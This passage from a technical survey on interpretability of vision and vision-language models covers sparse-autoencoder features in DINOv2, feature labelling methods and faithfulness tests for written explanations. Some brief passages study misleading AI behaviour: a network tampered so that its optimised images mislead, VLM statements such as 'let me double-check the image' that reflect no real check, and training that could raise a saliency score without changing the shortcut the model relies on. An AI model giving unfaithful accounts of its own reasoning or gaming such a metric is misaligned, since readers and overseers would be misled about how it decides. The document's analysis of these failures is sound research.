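Geirhos and colleagues also developed a method that needs no detector. Optimised images usually excite a unit far more than photographs do, so the researchers added a term to each unit that is zero for photographs and becomes active only at these extreme levels of activation. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

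Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such tampering may rarely be a realistic threat. In their more important experiment, they tested ordinary networks. If an optimised image for "cat" captures how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations produced by the two kinds of image, using the similarity between two photographs of the same class as an upper limit. They found that the networks processed optimised images and photographs largely along different paths, and concluded that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

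That conclusion may be too strong, since an optimised image could contain the correct pattern along with unnatural textures that activate other units. But a person looking at the image cannot tell which parts matter for photographs. Olah and colleagues describe a causal link between the feature and an artificial image, and that link may not hold for photographs. They recommend combining optimised images with top-activating examples, which show what the feature responds to in practice. Here, this would reveal the tampering, because the optimised image would show a donut and the top-activating photographs would show feathers.

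### Reading arrangement from weights

The weights of a convolutional network can show arrangement more directly. Each feature in a convolutional layer has a grid of weights, say 5 × 5, for each feature in the layer before, with one weight for each position in the window. A positive weight makes the later feature fire more when the earlier one is active at that position, and a negative weight makes it fire less.

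Olah and colleagues drew the grid of weights that connects a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, so the later feature fires when the earlier one is active at each point along that curve. The car detector they describe combines earlier features for windows and wheels. Its weights are highest at the top of the grid for windows and at the bottom for wheels, so windows above wheels excite it more than the reverse.

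Weight grids can also distinguish F, which requires the green square to be left of the blue one, from G, which requires only that both are present. Suppose an image is three cells wide and contains at most one square of each colour. A feature in the next layer adds up the weights for the cells where the squares are, subtracts 6, and outputs yes if the result is positive. These weights would implement the two rules:

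| Rule and earlier feature | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, green square | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| F, blue square | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| G, green square | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G, blue square | 4 | 4 | 4 |

F's weights for green decrease from left to right and its weights for blue increase, while G's weights are all the same. With green on the left and blue in the middle, F's total is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, so the answer is yes. If the squares are swapped, F's total is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, so the answer is no. A single square gives at most 4 − 6 = −2. G's total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 whenever both squares are present. The two classifiers' occlusion maps were identical on an image with green on the left.

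Olah and colleagues tested their explanation of how curve detectors work by setting all the weights by hand according to the algorithm they thought they had found. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They also rotated images that made a detector fire. As the angle changed, that detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started.

Weights are harder to read when units respond to several things. If a unit that responds to five things feeds another that responds to five, a single grid of weights combines 25 possible connections, which cannot be considered separately. In InceptionV1, many grids are calculated by multiplying two sets of weights, which ignores a step between them that sets negative values to zero. Each grid also covers only a small window, so the arrangement of distant objects depends on weights in several layers. Because the weights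 are the same for every image, they cannot show whether a particular decision relied on the car detector.

Transformers have no comparable grid. A weight in a convolution always connects two fixed relative positions, such as a cell and the one above it. A transformer applies most of its learned weights to each token separately, using the same weights for every patch. Information moves between patches only through attention, and the model computes the attention weights anew for each image, so no single weight stands for "a wheel two patches below". Averaging a head's attention over many images can show that it tends to attend to the patch above, but not what information it transfers from there. The first step, which turns pixels into patch tokens, is an exception because its weights have fixed positions within the patch.

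A vision transformer represents position within each token's vector. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders to predict each token's place in the grid from its DINOv2 vector. The decoders were nearly perfect in early layers and could recover exact coordinates up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. By the final layers, the position information had shrunk to a two-dimensional plane, enough for rough horizontal and vertical coordinates. Researchers therefore have to look for directions in a transformer's vectors to find where it represents arrangement.

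### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express another model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Stevens and colleagues compute the feature strengths $f(x)$ for a vector $x$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, as

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

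Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the vector, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. Suppose a token's vector is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could reconstruct the vector from the first two features, each with strength 2, or from the third alone with strength 2.83. The strengths add up to 4 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. Other versions have no penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

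The vectors that such a feature comes from determine whether it has a location. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on patch tokens, so they could draw an activation map by colouring each patch by the feature's strength there. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used the class token, which corresponds to no patch. They found features for broad categories such as whales and woodwind instruments, but they needed a separate relevancy map, a kind of saliency map, to show which part of an image had activated a feature.

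An activation map does not show whether the model used the feature. To test this, Stevens and colleagues change the feature's strength and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(f'(x) - f(x)\big)$$

Here $f'(x)$ is the edited list of strengths. The formula also keeps whatever part of $x$ the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers then run the edited vectors through the rest of the system and compare the output with the original. In a model that labels the regions of an image, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the rest of the scene. Edits to features for bird markings changed the predicted species. These tests show that a feature affects the output, but not whether its position does, because they don't move anything in the image.

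### Borders, positions and whole-image properties in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's representations of 1.4 million ImageNet images. The version of DINOv2 they used represents each image with 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that store information about the whole image. The SAE represents each token with about eight features, and its reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variation in the original vectors.

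To find out what the features are used for, Fel and colleagues examined simple classifiers that perform different tasks using DINOv2's tokens. They scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by the classifier's weight for the feature's direction. For segmentation, which labels the region each object covers, the 50 most important features all fired along the outlines of objects. Some responded to animals' ears, others to the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. These features give direct information about an object's shape, but their maps are no finer than the grid of 16 × 16 patches.

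Researchers studying how vision models estimate depth found features that respond to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes between fine and coarse texture. They distinguished these groups by altering the images and measuring which features' responses changed. For example, they warped images to disturb the perspective and blurred them to weaken the shadows. Many features responded to more than one kind of alteration.

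To find features tied to a place, Fel and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at every token position over all the images. They then calculated how spread out the average was, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activation at position $i$. A feature that fires equally in all 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits. One that fires equally in the 16 patches of the left-hand column, and nowhere else, has an entropy of 4 bits. Most features were spread widely, but some fired consistently in a narrow region, such as the left or bottom of the image. Three features were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

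"On the left of the image" gives spatial information about an object, but not its relation to other objects. If a green square and a blue square are both in the left half, a model might compare their positions to work out which is further left, but the activation map of a "left" feature would not show whether it did.

Several hundred other features fired only on the register tokens. They responded to properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. An ordinary activation map can't show these features, because register tokens don't correspond to locations in the image. Only one feature fired exclusively on the class token, and it did so for every image.

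### Features that fire away from their cause

Some of the most important features for classification, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features, fired almost everywhere except on the object. In photographs of rabbits, foxes and cats, such a feature was active across the surrounding patches and inactive on the animal. When the experimenters removed the animal, the feature disappeared from the background too, so it depended on the animal being present. Someone who saw only the activation map could easily conclude that the model relied on the background, for example that it recognised rabbits by grass.

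They showed this with two maps of the same feature and image. The activation map shows which tokens contain the feature, and the masking map shows which parts of the image the feature depends on. To make the masking map, they applied RISE's random masks to the image and measured the feature's activation instead of a class score, running the model 8,000 times per map. The activation map was bright around the animal, while the masking map was bright on the animal itself.

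A feature's activation map and masking map can be opposites. Suppose an image has four patches in a row, with a rabbit in the third, and an Elsewhere feature has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 3. Covering the rabbit reduces all the activations to zero, so the third patch gets an occlusion score of 3. Covering any other patch lowers the total by at most 1, which happens if the feature stops firing there. The third patch is therefore the only dark one in the activation map and the brightest in the masking map.

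Fel and colleagues show this display for Elsewhere features. The table adds what we expect for some other kinds of feature in a photograph of a rabbit on grass.

| Feature | Activation map | Masking map |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit's ear | Bright on the ear | Bright on the ear |
| Grass | Bright on the grass | Bright on the grass |
| Elsewhere, for rabbits | Bright around the rabbit | Bright on the rabbit |
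| Left side of the image | Bright on the left | Nearly even |
| Motion blur, on registers only | Nothing to draw | Probably spread over the image |

In this photograph, a grass feature and an Elsewhere feature could have almost the same activation map, and only the masking map would distinguish them. But the Elsewhere feature's masking map could look like that of an ordinary rabbit detector, so readers need both maps to see that information from one place affects the representation of another.

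Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere feature as a logical statement, "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that it makes classification more robust when something partly hides the object. The classifier they studied uses the class token and the average of the patch tokens, so evidence in a background patch counts as much as evidence in a patch on the object. For example, a feature with strength 0.5 in 200 of the 256 patches averages 0.39, more than the 0.16 average of a feature with strength 2 in 20 patches.

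The "not the object" part is less certain. Attention could spread information about the rabbit to all the patches, including the rabbit's own. But because the SAE keeps only a few features per token, more specific ones, such as ears and fur, might displace this feature on the rabbit itself. The feature would then be missing there even though the model had not learned any negation. The two maps would look the same in either case, but they do rule out the simpler reading that the feature detects the background.

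### Locating objects in CLIP and DINOv2

How well a feature's location matches the object also depends on the image encoder. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with I-JEPA, which is also self-supervised, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. They connected each encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2B-it as in LLaVA, and also trained the connecting layer so that an SAE for text could reconstruct the image tokens. The SAE's features already had word labels, so an image patch could activate a feature labelled "cat".

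For each image, the test used the three most active features at each layer of the language model and the image token that activated each feature most. Another language model kept only the features whose labels matched an object in the image. The score is the proportion of the remaining tokens that lay inside the matching object's box. DINOv2 scored 0.927, I-JEPA 0.702 and CLIP 0.201. In one example, the "cat" feature was strongest on the cat with DINOv2 but on a patch away from the cat with CLIP.

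A token chosen at random would sometimes land inside the box, so if the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, CLIP's score with Gemma-2-2B-it would be no better than chance. CLIP scored higher with Llama-3.1-8B and higher still with a larger Gemma model, so the poor result doesn't come from the encoder alone. DINOv2 still scored much higher than CLIP in every combination.

Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to training. CLIP's training compares a summary of the whole image with a caption, so it does little to make the encoder keep information about the cat in the cat's patches. DINOv2's training also includes predicting the content of individual patches. This explanation is plausible, but the encoders also differ in other ways. For example, Darcet and colleagues found that several transformers store information about the whole image in a few background tokens, which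 might also move a feature's strongest activation away from the object.

DINOv2's high score is compatible with the Elsewhere features because the test counts only the strongest token for each feature. A "cat" feature could be strongest on the cat while the background tokens still contained information about the cat.

Kravets and colleagues also edited the tokens at chosen positions. Adding the "cat" direction to the tokens at the dog's position could change the description from "a running dog" to "a running cat" without changing the rest of the scene. A local edit like this is better evidence that the language model uses the information at that location than a box score is.

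### Maps with holes

An activation map also depends on assumptions built into the SAE. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) that standard SAEs tend to split one object or region among several features. A map for grass, for example, might have holes where other features represent patches of the same lawn.

They trace the problem to the training objective, which adds up a separate error and penalty for each token. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the total. The objective therefore does not favour a feature that covers one connected region over one that covers the same number of scattered patches. Neighbouring tokens in DINOv2 are related, however, since a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

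Their remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, divides each patch's feature strengths into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble the neighbours' values, and a local part $r_i$ for details such as boundaries and small objects. Training adds a penalty on differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} w_{ij}\, \|s_i - s_j\|^2$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair of neighbours and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a row of four patches, the strengths 1, 1, 0, 0 have squared differences of 0, 1 and 0, totalling 1. The strengths 1, 0, 1, 0 also use two patches, but their squared differences total 3, so the connected pattern has a smaller penalty. A second penalty instead encourages contrast between neighbours in the local part.

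Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 with photographs in which people had marked the regions. For each class of region, they found the feature that detected it best and compared that feature's accuracy with that of a classifier trained for the class. For SAEs that keep the $k$ strongest features, the score from this comparison rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of whether feature strengths are more alike within a region than across its boundary rose from 15.5 to 25.9. SPATIAL-SAE recovered the known features in synthetic data better than standard SAEs in 96% of comparisons, averaged over four types.

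The synthetic results are good evidence that standard SAEs can fragment continuous features, but the synthetic features were designed to be smooth or compact. In DINOv2, nobody knows the true features, so a hole in a map could be an SAE error or an accurate record of what the network represents there. The comparison with marked regions mostly measures how well the maps match people's idea of an object, and a language model rather than people rated the maps' quality. In most tests, including those on DINOv2, SPATIAL-SAE also reconstructed the original vectors less accurately. Accuracy fell most for patterns that change sharply from one patch to the next, which may include details that matter for a decision.

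SPATIAL-SAE estimates the smooth part of an activation map from each patch's neighbours, without using the patch itself. A bright patch in this part therefore means that the surrounding patches suggest the feature, which makes the map easier to read as a region but less exact about where the evidence is.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model gives an image scores for a list of concepts, such as "red beak" or "long tail", and predicts the class from those scores alone. The scores themselves may still depend on the wrong parts of the image. A score for "red beak" could come from the colour of the wings, if red beaks and red wings usually occur together in the training data. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, cite evidence that the concepts in these models are often incorrectly grounded in the image. Stevens and colleagues point out that users can edit the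 concepts only in the last layer, where the concepts have no spatial resolution.

Ordinary concept bottleneck models therefore don't reliably respect location. Even with perfectly grounded concepts, one score per concept would leave out the arrangement. F and G would both get the explanation "green square: 1, blue square: 1", unless the list included a concept such as "green left of blue".

Wittenmayer and colleagues try to restore location information by training an SAE on individual patches. They use CLIP's patch features, but first smooth them with a guide learned from DINO, so that similar patches get similar features. Each concept then has a heatmap as well as a name. Five crowd workers judged each of about 1,000 concepts, and the researchers report that the ratings were highly consistent with each concept having a single meaning. The heatmaps are activation maps, so they show where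 a concept fires, but not necessarily which part of the image caused it to fire.

The model also links its concepts as parents and children. It makes "turtle" the parent of "turtle shell" if "turtle" is nearly always active in the patches where "turtle shell" is active. Such a link can express that one thing is part of another or a more specific kind of it, but not a spatial relation, such as the shell being above the legs.

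## What do written explanations report, and are they faithful?

Written explanations include feature labels, rationales and verbalised heatmaps, which put a saliency map into words. All three read like ordinary statements about a photograph, but the software that writes them may have a lot of access to the model or none. For example, an image-captioning program can write a fluent reason for a classifier's decision without any information from the classifier.

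### Labels for features

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of convolutional networks with images whose regions people had marked by concept. Let $M_k(x)$ be the area of image $x$ where unit $k$ is strongly active, and $L_c(x)$ the area that people marked as concept $c$. The score is the area they share, divided by the area that either covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

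If a unit is active over 100 pixels, lamps cover 80 and the two areas share 60, the score for "lamp" is 60/120, or 0.5.

The score depends on location, because the unit has to fire on the lamps. But the label is only a word, and it can mislead if the unit responds to an arrangement. For example, a unit might fire on a green square only if there is a blue square to its right. If half of the green squares meet this condition, the unit scores 0.5 for "green". A unit that covered half of every green square would get the same label and score.

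MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) describes a unit in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. It collects the images that activate the unit most, and a captioning model describes what they have in common. That model was trained on descriptions people wrote for such sets of images.

CLIP-Dissect, also from 2022, replaces the human descriptions with CLIP, which can score how similar any image is to any phrase. The method records how strongly a unit fires on each image in a large collection, then picks the phrase whose similarity scores follow the same pattern. For a convolutional unit, it first reduces each activation map to a single number, which discards where in the image the unit fired before any phrase is compared.

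Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) designed *DeVil* to keep location information in written descriptions. They trained a small network to turn a vision model's feature vectors into a prompt for a language model, which writes the description. They averaged the vectors over the image grid during training because the training captions describe whole photographs. To describe one place in an image, they pass in the vector from a single grid cell. They prepared the network for such inputs by randomly leaving out cells and layers during training.

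In one photograph, the bottom-left cell produced the description "pizza on a wooden table". The reader knows where the description applies because someone chose the cell. The word "on" may reflect something in the cell's vector, but a language model trained on many captions would probably generate "on" between "pizza" and "table" anyway.

Most labelling methods only find words that fit the images. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which MIT researchers introduced in 2024, also runs experiments. A vision-language model writes code to find images that activate a unit, generate or edit other images, and measure the response, and then revises its label. If "dog" seems to fit, the agent can generate the same scene without the dog. It could also test whether the unit responds to the order of two objects by generating images with both orders, as long as its model generates that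 hypothesis and the image generator draws the order correctly.

How well such an agent works depends heavily on the underlying model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced comparison of labelling methods, reports that several open models failed to write working code for MAIA or lost track of the images in long prompts. Even with GPT-4o, the first run produced no description for about 10 units of a ResNet and about 20 of a vision transformer.

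### Testing labels on new images

A good label should make it possible to predict when its feature fires. Researchers can test this by giving the label to a second model, called a simulator, which predicts the activations, and comparing its predictions with the real activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows examples in which the predicted and real activations agree, for neurons that respond to image tokens, to text tokens or to both.

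The result depends on what the labelling model and the simulator receive. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the labelling prompt lists image patches, each with an activation score and a caption, such as a description of a grassy field or a cloudy sky. A model could not use captions like these to discover the DINOv2 feature, found by Fel and colleagues, that fires on the left of the image regardless of what is there. In the examples, the same language model, Gemma4-12b, is both labeller and simulator, so it might make the same mistake when reading a label as it made when writing it.

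*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adds location to the prompt. A model labels each feature from up to five top-activating samples, either with or without attention heatmaps drawn over the images. It then has to distinguish further samples that activate the feature from random ones. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

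$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In early results, the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2. This suggests that seeing where the activity occurs helps a model describe it, though better descriptions of the objects alone could explain the gain.

Random images are a poor test of a label for a relational feature. Suppose a feature fires when a green square is left of a blue square, and someone labels it "a green square and a blue square". If the test has five images with green on the left and five random photographs, the label gets an F1 of 1. If we add five images with blue on the left, the label predicts that the feature will fire on ten images, but it fires on only five. Precision is now 0.5 and recall is still 1, so F1 falls to 0.67. Leaving out "left of" lowers the score only if the test includes images with the opposite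 order.

### Rationales for a classifier's decisions

Some systems, such as NLX-GPT, which combines a vision model with a language model, learn to write rationales from examples in which people justify an answer. People explain why they would choose an answer, which may not be why a network chose it. Some generators also receive the classifier's prediction and its image features, but Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) argue in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* that these generators still have no information about how the classifier reached its decision.

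One method builds the rationale from the classifier's neurons. It uses LRP to select the ten neurons with the most influence on the prediction and MILAN to describe what each detects. It then divides each neuron's activation map into a 3 × 3 grid and lists the cells where the activation exceeded half of its maximum. GPT-4 turns these descriptions and locations into text. According to one explanation, the classifier chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the image, mountains in the upper half and walkways at the bottom.

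This rationale gives position to within about a third of the image's width and height. A reader can't work out the squares' order if both are in the same cell of the 3 × 3 grid, but can if the green square is in the left column and the blue one is in the right. Even then, a classifier that computes F, which requires that order, and one that computes G, which requires only that both squares are present, could have the same influential neurons and therefore the same rationale.

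Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the rationales in three experiments. In the first, annotators used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area. In the second, they left only those parts visible. In the third, they read the explanation and selected up to five neurons from a list of MILAN labels, and the researchers then switched those neurons off. The table gives the share of images for which the predicted class changed.

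| Source of the explanation | Cited parts covered (higher is better) | Only cited parts visible (lower is better) | Chosen neurons switched off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 88% | 66% | 66% |

The first result may be partly due to length: these explanations are longer and mention more places, so annotators may have covered more of the image. The result for neurons is stronger and shows that readers could identify neurons that mattered to the decision. However, the list used the same MILAN phrases as the rationale, so the annotators could match them by wording. Switching off a neuron also has the same effect whether its label is right or wrong. Because the researchers switched it off everywhere, the experiment did not test whether "bottom-right corner" was the correct location.

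The last step, turning the list into text, added some errors. Annotators found that 8% of the texts contained claims with no basis in the list and that 82% had correct spatial information.

### Translating the features behind a decision

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) present TEXTER, a more recent method that also starts from influential features but finds words for them differently. They criticise earlier methods for matching text to the whole image. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, one such method explained the prediction "cat" with "cushions".

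TEXTER uses Integrated Gradients to select the six features that contributed most to the predicted class. For transformers, these features come from an SAE, because the original units gave poor results. TEXTER then optimises an image to activate all six features. A linear map converts the classifier's vector for this "concept image" into CLIP's format, and TEXTER picks the three most similar phrases from a bank of 130. For the cat, the explanation becomes "whisker spots".

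This procedure keeps the content of the decisive features but loses their location. The optimiser builds the concept image from scratch, so the whiskers in it need not be where the cat's whiskers are. It also tends to repeat patterns across the image. To reduce the effect of this repetition, Yamauchi and colleagues take six random crops with sides 25–30% as long as the original and average their similarity scores. This step loses any arrangement that spans more than a crop.

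They nevertheless suggest that transformers use relational information. For a photograph of bee-eaters, a kind of bird, the explanations for two transformers included phrases such as "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display", while a ResNet's included "colorful plumage". The phrase bank came from language models that were given the class name, so it already contained facts about these birds. A concept image with repeated birds might also match "pair bonding" better than one with a single bird. A better test would be to move one of the birds away and see whether the classifier's output changed.

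TEXTER has three kinds of evidence for its faithfulness. First, the classifier usually assigns the concept image to the same class as the original image. For a standard vision transformer, this happened 99% of the time with the SAE and 11% without it. But the concept image was optimised to activate features that favour that class, and Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process optimised images and photographs along largely different paths.

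Second, TEXTER's phrases match the concept images better than the phrases from the earlier method, Text-To-Concept. For a ResNet-50, TEXTER's CLIP score is 0.227 and Text-To-Concept's is 0.207. This comparison is close to circular, because TEXTER chooses its phrases by their similarity to those images. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs, on a different dataset, Text-To-Concept scored higher.

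The third test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. A separate model marks the image region that each phrase describes, and the researchers delete or insert the regions in order of their scores. They also included phrases chosen at random from the bank:

| Classifier | Deletion: random, Text-To-Concept, TEXTER (lower is better) | Insertion: random, Text-To-Concept, TEXTER (higher is better) |
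|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.300, 0.308, 0.280 | 0.482, 0.481, 0.490 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.338, 0.338, 0.288 | 0.508, 0.498, 0.549 |
| Vision transformer | 0.292, 0.292, 0.270 | 0.384, 0.390, 0.405 |

TEXTER scored best each time, but random phrases scored nearly as well. Many phrases in the bank describe the same object, so they lead to similar regions. For example, Yamauchi and colleagues note that a deletion test may not distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern". They also acknowledge that their main scores do not directly measure causal faithfulness.

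### Putting a heatmap into words

A written description of a heatmap is faithful to the model only if the words match the map and the map matches the model, so an accurate description of a misleading map is still misleading. In 2023, Feldhus and colleagues studied how well the words match the map for text classifiers, whose heatmaps highlight words. They compared templates filled in by a search algorithm with descriptions by GPT-3.5. The templates were faithful to the map by design but less helpful. People rated GPT-3.5's descriptions much more highly, though these did not reliably preserve the numbers.

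Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, add words to the maps of image classifiers. For each feature $j$, they find the training images that activate it most and least, and calculate the direction $p_j$ in CLIP's vector space that best separates the two groups. The heatmap and the text then use the same importance weights $w_j^c$ for class $c$:

$$V_c = \sum_j w_j^c A_j, \qquad T_c = \sum_j w_j^c a_j p_j$$

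$A_j$ is the activation map of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is the average of that map. The method expresses $T_c$ as a combination of a few phrases from a vocabulary. Averaging removes the information about position. For example, if a green square sits to the left of a blue one in a row of two cells, the green feature has activations (1, 0) and the blue feature has (0, 1), so both average 0.5. If the squares swap places, both averages are still 0.5, so the text stays the same.

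To recover some of the spatial information, Zhao and colleagues divide the features into groups, one for each selected phrase, and draw a separate heatmap for each group. For an American egret, they show maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" that highlight different regions. The reader can then see where each property applies, but still has no text about how the regions relate.

An experiment with computer-generated objects tested TextCAM on two classifiers trained on the same image features, one to distinguish cubes from balls and the other red from blue. The classifiers' heatmaps for the same image were nearly identical, but TextCAM named the shape for the first and the colour for the second in all 100 test images for each classifier. This supports the claim that words can identify a property that a heatmap doesn't show. The task was easy, though, because the vocabulary had only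 six words, three for shapes and three for colours.

A second experiment used a shape classifier whose training images mostly paired each shape with one colour. Removing 175 of its 2,048 features raised accuracy on images with balanced colours from 75.7% to 84.3%, and TextCAM's most frequent words shifted from colour to shape. These results are consistent with TextCAM's text being faithful, but the rise in accuracy doesn't itself validate the text, because a separate colour classifier selected the features to remove.

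### Which relations the vocabulary can express

A method that selects from a fixed list cannot report a relation that is not on the list. The table shows the options available to the methods.

| Method | Source of the words | Position and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Human annotations of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours | No relational category |
| TEXTER | Phrases of one to three words for an object's features and its surroundings | Not requested, though some phrases name interactions |
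| TextCAM | Single words and short fixed phrases for colours, textures, shapes, abstract concepts and things | Not requested |
| DeViL | Free text from a language model, with three million web captions as training data | Present in the output, as in "on a wooden table" |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | MILAN phrases and named image positions | Position, from which readers can infer some relations |

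TEXTER's limit of three words would exclude "green left of blue". Adding such phrases to the list would not be enough, because methods that match phrases through CLIP also need CLIP to distinguish "green left of blue" from "blue left of green". Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP and similar models often fail to score the correct caption higher than one with the objects swapped. TEXTER and TextCAM both use early versions of CLIP.

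### A vision-language model's own words

A vision-language model can write the rationale for its own answer, without a separate generator. The rationale can include any relation the model has words for. But the model writes it by predicting one word after another, and nothing in this process ensures that the rationale describes the computation that produced the answer.

A model can write its rationale before or after its answer. Reasoning written first, often called a chain of thought, becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer, whereas a rationale written afterwards cannot. Even so, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found evidence in eight open models that explanations written after the answer were more faithful. When removing an object from an image substantially changed the answer probabilities, these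 explanations mentioned the object more consistently than the chains of thought did.

One of its tests correlates whether an explanation mentions each object with how much removing that object changes the answer probabilities. If removing four objects one at a time has effects of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the explanations mention only the first two, the correlation is 0.97. A model that listed everything in the image would do well on a simpler test that checks only whether explanations mention the objects that change the answer, but the correlation would not reward it, because its mentions would not vary with the effects.

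This finding doesn't prove that explanations written after the answer are more faithful, because a chain of thought may influence the answer through text unrelated to the edited object. The paper also warns that visible traces of the image editing could change the answer, as grey patches can in deletion tests.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) starts from what the explanation claims. A language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes one concept while leaving the rest of the image alone. The vision-language model then answers the question again and writes a new explanation. A judge, also a language model, gives two scores of 0 or 1. The first is for whether the new answer is consistent with the edit, and the second is for whether the new explanation reflects it. The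 final score is their product:

$$\text{CCS}_i = \text{PCS}_i \cdot \text{NCC}_i$$

An answer that changes correctly alongside an explanation that ignores the edit scores 1 × 0 = 0.

This design can expose a false claim about arrangement if the edit changes the arrangement. Suppose a model that follows G answers yes and explains that "the green square is left of the blue one". If the editor swapped the squares, the model would still answer yes, but a judge who believed the explanation would expect no, so the score would be 0. If the editor changed the green square to red instead, the model would correctly answer no, and the false explanation could pass.

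Redundant evidence is a problem here, as it is for occlusion, because changing only one of two cited signs may not change the answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allows for this in its prompts, which instruct the system to apply edits cumulatively when an explanation cites several concepts and specify that an edit need not change the answer. Cumulative edits can show that the concepts mattered together, but not how much each one mattered.

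Some models also write about what they are doing, with phrases such as "let me double-check the image". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests these claims by replacing the image after the model has written some reasoning about a question. The experimenters then have the model continue from a statement that it is looking again. The model processes the new image from scratch, so it has full access to the changed evidence. If it keeps describing the old image, the statement was not evidence of a real check.

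Models did worse with more earlier reasoning, and those trained to produce long reasoning declined most sharply. This may be because models rely more on their own text as it grows. The test is artificial, since images don't normally change halfway through an answer, and a model may have learned to keep its account consistent. Either way, a reader who takes "I checked again" as independent confirmation would be misled.

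### Tying the words to image regions

If a rationale mentions a dog, a heatmap for those words could show whether the dog in the image influenced them. *Saliency-R1* calculates such maps for a vision-language model and trains the model to improve them. It measures how much each image token directly raises the score of a generated word through attention, including the effect of the value vectors, which raw attention maps leave out.

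To connect the image to the answer through the written reasoning, the method multiplies two sets of attention weights, from image to reasoning and from reasoning to answer:

$$\tilde{A}_{\text{image} \to \text{answer}} = A_{\text{image} \to \text{reasoning}}\, A_{\text{reasoning} \to \text{answer}}$$

If a patch contributes to a reasoning word with weight 0.5, and that word contributes to the answer with weight 0.4, the patch gets a weight of 0.2 along this route.

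During training, the model receives separate rewards for correct answers, the right format, and the share of saliency that falls inside a box that people drew around the relevant part of the image. The training set has 8,080 questions. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, compared with 25.3% for a model trained without the saliency reward.

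*Saliency-R1* treats this overlap as a measure of faithfulness, but if a model relies on a shortcut in the background, a faithful map of it would get a low reward. Any test that compares maps with boxes has this problem. Training could raise the score by making the model use the right evidence. It could also raise the score by shifting the direct contributions, which the map measures, while the model still relies on the shortcut through indirect contributions, which the map omits. Because the reward and the evaluation use the same quantity, a higher score doesn't show which of these happened.

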